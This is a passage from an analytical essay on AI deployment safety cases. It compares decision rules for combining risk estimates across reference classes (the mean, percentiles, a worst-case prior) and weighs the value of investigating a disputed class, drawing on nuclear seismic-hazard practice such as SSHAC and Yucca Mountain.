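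This is a useful check on Bayesian model averaging, which gave 0.053% after the same 50 releases. Its equal weights put half the probability on rates of 1 in 10,000 or lower and split the rest between exactly 1 in 1,000 and exactly 1 in 10. If the analysts can defend only the claim that half the probability lies at 1 in 10,000 or lower, the conservative estimate is 0.56%. The estimates differ tenfold because model averaging assumes that no rate lies between those of C and D.

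The worst prior changes with the evidence. With 500 clean releases, the doubt would move from 1 in 49 to about 1 in 500. Critics can object that a prior is supposed to be fixed beforehand, but nobody has to believe this one. It gives an upper bound that holds for every prior consistent with the stated belief.

Under this method, a reviewer who is certain only that the rate is no higher than the limit of 1 in 1,000 gets an estimate of exactly 1 in 1,000. If the reviewer has any doubt, the estimate stays above the limit however many clean releases there are. A safety case therefore has to support a claim stricter than the limit, with enough confidence that the remaining doubt doesn't push the estimate over it.

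### Classes invented to change the verdict

If every reference class must meet the safety limit, an opponent can block a deployment by proposing one class whose rate exceeds it. The developer can't outweigh that class with better evidence about the others. Since someone can always imagine a worse analogy, the rule could block every deployment.

The mean offers limited protection against this, because a class with a rate of 1 in 2 would push the average of A, B and C over the limit with only 0.13% of the weight. Nobody can judge relevance finely enough to justify giving such a class 0.2% rather than 0.1%, yet that choice would decide the case.

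Rules based on a share of the weight encourage the opposite trick. If a developer adds three more classes with the same rate as A, all seven classes get equal weight and 86% of the weight is on classes that meet the safety limit. The system then meets the 84% rule, although the mean is still 1.4%.

The remedy in each case is to control which classes are included. The SSHAC procedure requires a model's advocates to defend it in front of rivals, and excludes the model if they can't. Reference classes could face the same test. This works only if the regulator fixes both the limit and the decision rule in advance. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with thresholds set beforehand, but such a threshold is ambiguous until the regulator specifies whether the mean, a percentile or the worst class has to meet it.

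With those protections, the mean seems the best of the four rules for a possible catastrophe. It accounts for how bad the worst class is, and analysts can't change it by describing the same uncertainty in more detail. It depends on the weight given to D, but that is a serious problem only when reasonable weights fall on both sides of the break-even weight of 0.63%.

### When to investigate instead of reweighting

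If all the reviewers give D more than its break-even weight, they gain nothing by arguing about the exact weight. They would do better to find out whether D applies to the new system at all.

With the figures used earlier, a decision-maker who gives D 25% of the weight refuses deployment and gains nothing. An investigation that settled the question would clear the system three times out of four, with an average gain of 0.63 units each time it did. The investigation is therefore worth up to 0.47 units, almost half the benefit of deployment.

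| Weight on D now | Value of settling whether D applies, in units | Strength of evidence needed to approve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.47 | 52 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 17 to 1 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | None, since the system already passes |

The last column shows how many times more probable the findings must be if D is the wrong guide than if it is the right one. At 2%, fairly weak evidence would be enough. In the last row, the system passes on the mean, but an investigation is still worth half a unit because it might prevent a disastrous approval. Making A's rate more precise is worth nothing, since no rate below 1 in 100,000 would change the verdict.

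The decision rule also affects whether a developer has a reason to investigate. If every class must pass, lowering D's weight from 25% to 1% doesn't help, because only refuting D completely would change the result. *Impact Site Response Epistemic Uncertainty Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Framework*, a paper from an engineering firm, describes a similar problem with the mean. It found that more data about a site could lower the 84th percentile of the shaking, but American guidelines use the mean and so don't capture this benefit. For class D, using the mean does give the developer a reason to investigate, because evidence against D lowers the estimate directly.

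Investigation can also increase the reported uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that later studies of the same site usually reported less uncertainty, but not at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed store for American nuclear waste. There, the spread between models on one measure of shaking more than doubled from a preliminary study to a full SSHAC study, probably because the later team examined the uncertainty more thoroughly. A developer who investigates class D should therefore state beforehand which findings would raise its weight, because a favorable result is evidence for the system only if some possible result could have counted against it.
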